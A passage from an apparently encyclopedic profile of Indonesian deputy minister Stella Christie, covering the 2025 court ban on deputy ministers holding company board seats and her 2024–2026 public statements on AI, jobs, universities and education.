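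One objection is that a deputy minister may have to supervise a company that her ministry's decisions affect. A constitutional scholar quoted by UGM (2025), the news service of Gadjah Mada University, called the risk particularly high when the company works in the ministry's field. This objection applies less to Christie than to many of the others, because her ministry does not regulate oil and gas. The objection that one person cannot do both jobs properly applies to her fully. Her appointment also raises the question of what a psychologist of child development adds to an oil company's board, although commissioners do not all need the same expertise.

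The practice of deputy ministers sitting on the boards of state companies, and the defence of it, predate Prabowo's government. In 2020 the Constitutional Court dismissed a case on other grounds but stated that the ban on ministers holding other posts also covered deputies. Erick Thohir, then the minister for state enterprises, replied that this statement was not part of the ruling itself and that his ministry needed the deputies' abilities. The Jakarta Post's *Constitutional Court says deputy ministers should not hold jobs in SOEs* (2020) listed deputies on the boards of Pertamina, the state electricity company and a large state bank.

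The court rejected the legal part of that defence on 28 August 2025. In a case brought by Viktor Santoso Tandiasa, a constitutional lawyer, it held that its earlier reasoning had always been binding. It barred ministers and deputy ministers from serving as commissioners or directors of state or private companies, holding other state offices, or leading organisations funded by the state budget. The Constitutional Court's *Court Bans Deputy Ministers from Holding Concurrent Positions* (2025) explains the judges' reasoning that deputies must give their work their full attention, that commissioners also need enough time for theirs, and that the ban helps prevent conflicts of interest. The vote was seven to two, according to The Jakarta Post's *Top court bans deputy ministers from moonlighting* (2025).

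However, the court gave the government up to two years, until 28 August 2027, to find replacements. VOI's *The Palace Learns The Constitutional Court's Decision* reports that the state secretary, Prasetyo Hadi, said on the day of the ruling that the government respected the decision and needed time to respond. The government then put three more deputy ministers on the board of Telkom, the state telecommunications company. In VOI's *Aji Mumpung Multiples Deputy Minister Positions With SOE Commissioners*, Viktor accuses it of exploiting the transition period. His complaint is strong, because the court allowed the time for replacing deputies already on boards, and new appointments add to the number who must leave.

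In September 2025 a parliamentary team wrote the ban into a draft revision of the law on state companies. The deputy speaker, Sufmi Dasco Ahmad, described the ruling as allowing deputies to serve as commissioners for at most two years (Al Hasan, 2025, *Revised SOE law bans ministers and deputies from holding dual roles*). His description makes the transition period sound like a term of office, but the court had set one deadline for everyone, so a deputy who joined a board in 2026 would not get two years.

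It is unclear whether Christie was still on the Pertamina Hulu Energi board in December 2026. If so, she was within the transition period, but she will have to give up one of the two jobs by the end of August 2027.

The ministry still listed her as deputy minister in early December. Tsinghua University also continues to list her as a professor, and it is unclear whether she is formally on leave. The court's ban does not appear to cover that position, because a professorship at a Chinese university is neither a company directorship nor an Indonesian state office. But the judges' concern about a deputy minister's time would still apply if she were also running her laboratory.

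## Her public statements on artificial intelligence, 2024 to 2026

Christie began speaking publicly about AI within weeks of taking office, mostly to students and universities. Her basic advice has hardly changed since then. She tells people to decide what problem they want to solve before turning to AI, and to check what it produces. But she has become more worried about what AI could do to jobs and universities.

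### Using AI well, 2024 and 2025

On 14 November 2024, Christie spoke at Indonesia AI Day in Jakarta. Raidi (2024), in *Deputy Minister Stella Christie Urges Against Overreliance on ChatGPT*, reports that she complained that Indonesian workers often used ChatGPT only to finish tasks faster. As an example, she said that if she wanted to write about producing electric batteries in Indonesia but didn't know much about the components, she would use ChatGPT to collect information and then analyse it herself.

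At a women's innovation event in South Jakarta, also in late 2024, she said that digital tools should make people more efficient and develop their abilities, but that AI might do the opposite if it brought too much uploading and administration. According to Antara (2024), she promised a circular advising universities on using such tools efficiently. It is unclear whether the ministry issued it.

In February 2025 Christie asked the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) to develop an education policy on AI. *Stella Christie Urges ASEAN to Develop Education Policy on AI Readiness* (Manggalani, 2025) reports that she defined AI literacy as judging whether AI can solve a problem, understanding why it cannot solve some problems, and combining it with human work. At a YARSI University graduation ceremony that year, she defined it more narrowly as the ability to interpret and check what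 AI produces. She also told the graduates that they had to understand other people if they did not want AI to replace them (Antara, 2025).

She gave her most concrete example in June 2025, at a Jakarta symposium on the workforce and the digital sector. Her team had asked an AI system to calculate Indonesia's chances of qualifying for the football World Cup. In Yeni Şafak's *Over-reliance on AI could undermine inclusive economic growth, warns Indonesian official* (2025), she says the AI "lied", because it gave estimates without computing all the possibilities. A proper calculation would go through the possible results of the remaining matches, work out who qualifies in each case and add up the chances. A language model can also produce a plausible number without doing this, and the user cannot tell from the number whether it did. Newer models can write and run a program to do the calculation,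 but the user still has to check that they did.

In a statement that VOI's *Facing The Threat Of Automatically 92 Million Work* (2025) dates to 14 October 2025, Christie named four wider risks of AI: job losses and inequality, weak cybersecurity, disinformation, and a widening digital divide. She said AI would not replace people with empathy, creativity and analytical skill. Yet Antara (2025) reports that she also cited a study in which ChatGPT's answers scored higher than doctors' for empathy and accuracy in some medical cases. If the study is right, empathy alone may not protect a job, at least one that consists of answering questions.

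She also cited a World Economic Forum projection that AI would create 97 million jobs by 2025 and eliminate 92 million. These numbers seem to come from two different forecasts, neither of which was about AI alone. The forum's 2020 report projected 97 million jobs created and 85 million lost by 2025. Its 2025 report projected 170 million created and 92 million lost by 2030.

### A national strategy, early 2026

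Early in 2026, at the Santri Scientific Festival in Malang, East Java, Christie asked students whether it was wise "to spend huge sums training artificial intelligence instead of educating young people". According to Antara (2026), she said that experts were still debating the question.

On 22 April, Christie gave a keynote on AI governance at the Centre for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Jakarta. GovInsider's *Indonesia must focus on the problems AI is meant to solve* reports her argument that the country should first name the national problems it wants AI to solve. Otherwise, she said, it will only use AI that others have created, and may end up supplying data to foreign companies for little in return. She wanted Indonesia's largest investments to go into people.

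A European Union delegate asked about dependence on large models from the United States and China. Christie replied that AI needs algorithms, data and computing power, and that Indonesia would find it extremely difficult to catch up in algorithms. Computing power was a similar problem, because training a single large model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. But Indonesia, the world's fourth most populous country, had data. "If we control the data, we can buy algorithms and computing power," she said.

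That plan works only if companies cannot get the data elsewhere, and much of what Indonesians write is already public online. The argument is stronger for records that Indonesian institutions hold, such as hospital data, but selling access to them would raise serious privacy problems.

Christie also defended research with no immediate use. In Antara's *Deputy minister presses for ethics in Indonesia's AI development* (2026), she pointed out that GPS grew out of fundamental research and AI out of the question of whether machines can think. This is slightly at odds with her demand that Indonesia start from its problems, unless she meant that to apply to AI spending rather than to science in general.

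On 4 May she made her strongest claim for human abilities, in a statement to young people. *Facing AI, Deputy Minister Stella Urges Youth to Master Critical Thinking* (Nugraha, 2026) reports her view that evaluating, criticising and making decisions are uniquely human skills that machines cannot replicate, and that AI would therefore never replace humans. She recommended that people training for digital work also learn to analyse, with help from philosophy and the social sciences.

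### Jobs, universities and data centres, July to November 2026

By the summer Christie was talking more about AI's costs. Republika's *Wamendikti Stella Ajak Generasi Muda Berpikir Kritis dalam Pemanfaatan Kecerdasan Buatan* (2026) reported on 31 July that she had urged 240 Tanoto Foundation scholarship holders at a gathering in Riau to use AI critically. On 5 August she told thousands of new students at the Sepuluh Nopember Institute of Technology (ITS) that AI might be a bubble, like the Dutch tulip trade or the dot-com boom. According to ITS News' *Deputy Minister Stella Encourages ITS New Students to Think Critically* (2026), she compared the electricity and water needs of AI data centres to those of large countries and asked whether the benefits justified them.

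In the same talk she said the threat of replacement was real, even for computer science graduates. Three months earlier, in May, she had said AI would never replace humans. Both statements can be true if she meant in May that some people will always be needed, although some graduates may still be unable to find work.

On 26 August, at a forum at the Bandung Institute of Technology, she sounded more positive. RRI's *Deputy Minister* (2026) reports that she saw significant opportunities for AI in research, mathematics, business and education. She said humans still had to ask the fundamental questions and "curate" the answers, by which she meant selecting what is valuable and understanding its context.

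Her position on computing power had also shifted by 18 September, when she spoke to business communicators in Jakarta. In April she had treated it as something Indonesia would have to buy. According to Antara's *AI can boost Indonesia's strategic global position* (2026), she now proposed that Indonesia supply it from data centres running on the country's renewable energy. The two positions are compatible, because a country can host data centres without training its own leading models. But hosting gives limited control, since the chips and models may still belong to foreign companies. Renewable power would address only part of the concern she raised in August, because data centres would still need water.

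On 28 October, discussing graduates' prospects, Christie urged universities to understand that AI develops exponentially, so progress that seems slow at first can suddenly become very fast. This is consistent with her warning about a bubble, because investors can pay too much for a technology that keeps improving, as they did with the internet in the 1990s.

Antara News reports that she expected entry-level jobs to decline because AI could do many junior tasks more cheaply. *Gen Z's hiring hell is real* (Fore, 2026) describes a survey in which one in three employers said they were already replacing entry-level roles with AI. The survey relied on employers' own reports and did not count lost jobs, and the situation in Indonesia may differ.

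Christie proposed a standardised national survey to compare graduates' skills with what employers need. It could show which skills universities should strengthen and where they produce more graduates than the job market can take. But if AI changes as quickly as she expects, the results will soon be out of date, and the government will have to repeat the survey often.

She went further on 13 November, when she closed a national higher education summit at Airlangga University. She said people were now questioning the existence of universities. Pramitha (2026) reports in *Wamendiktisaintek Soroti Tantangan Kampus di Tengah Pesatnya Perkembangan AI* that she asked each university to say what its students, courses and lecturers offer that AI does not. In 2024, by contrast, she had asked how universities could use AI efficiently.

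### Her research and AI

Tsinghua University lists relational abstraction in AI among Christie's research interests, along with computational models of attention. VOI's *Stella Christie Hopes Indonesian Students Can Optimize How To Learn*, a profile from the time of her appointment, describes her as combining studies of humans, animals and AI to ask why people are smart. It is unclear whether she has published an experiment on an AI system.

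In her speeches, Christie draws on cognitive science mainly to argue that people learn from far less data than machines do. At CSIS she said that a three-year-old anywhere can speak the local language, while language models need enormous amounts of text. She called the ability to form abstractions from little data an advantage that education should protect. The comparison is fair as a point about learning, though a child also has years of seeing, touching and talking to people. The Jakarta Post's *Don't rush to bring AI into classrooms* (2026) reports her saying that a toddler's brain is more capable than the most advanced AI, but the comparison does not show this, because a system that learns inefficiently can still become more capable.

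Christie does not mention her own experiments in the reported remarks, but her 2010 study fits the argument and also qualifies it. Many of the children needed very little data, but mainly when they could compare two examples side by side.

Other researchers have used that study in testing AI. *KIVA* (Yiu, Qraitem and colleagues, 2024) cites it as part of the developmental research behind its 4,300-item test of visual analogies. Someone taking the test sees an everyday object change in colour, size, number or orientation. They identify first the kind of change, then exactly how the object changed, and finally which of three pictures shows the same change in a new object.

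The researchers gave the test to adults, children aged three to five and four AI models that could process images. The models could usually identify what had changed, but they were worse at saying how it had changed and at applying the change to a new object. They did not match even three-year-olds on changes in number or reflection. The result supports Christie's view of AI as it was in 2024, but it is weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026. Yiu and colleagues cite Christie, but that does not mean she agrees with their conclusions.

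### Can machines judge?

Christie's claim that machines cannot replicate human judgement is hard to assess as she put it, because judgement covers several abilities. Some evaluation is already mechanical, such as when a program checks whether each step of a formal mathematical proof follows from the previous ones, without relying on anyone's opinion. Deciding which research question is most worth asking is closer to what Christie means by curation, and no program can settle that in the same way.

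Her own examples do not show that machines will never judge as well as people do. The World Cup estimate shows that one AI system gave an unreliable answer in 2025 and that people had to catch the mistake. The medical study she cited suggests that AI can sometimes do better than experts at work that calls for some judgement. Her practical advice does not depend on the claim about machines never matching people, because checking an AI system's answers is worthwhile as long as it makes mistakes that people can catch.

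### Does AI help pupils learn?

At CSIS, Christie warned against introducing AI in elementary schools, saying it could harm children's critical thinking. This was advice, not policy, because a different ministry is responsible for those schools. She cited an MIT study in which students who wrote essays unaided produced the best ones and those who used ChatGPT produced the worst. But essay quality measures learning only indirectly, because a student can hand in a good essay and learn little from writing it.

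The study gives some support to Christie's advice that students should not rely on AI to solve classroom problems. It gives weaker support for keeping AI out of elementary schools altogether, because it tested only essay writing. A pupil might also use AI to explain a mistake or set practice questions, and the essay results provide little evidence of whether that would help or harm a young child.

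### Safety and regulation

Christie's known statements on AI mainly concern education, jobs and national capability. She came closest to a position on regulation in October 2025, when she said AI would strengthen Indonesia "if we can direct, regulate, and monitor it properly". She did not say what the rules should be. In September 2026 she called for strong data protection and governance in the public and private sectors, again without proposing a particular law.

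At CSIS she praised the founding of Anthropic, an AI company started by former OpenAI researchers who were concerned about the direction of AI development. She cited it as an example of scientists acting with integrity, but did not discuss the dangers that concerned them. She has made no known statement on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend.
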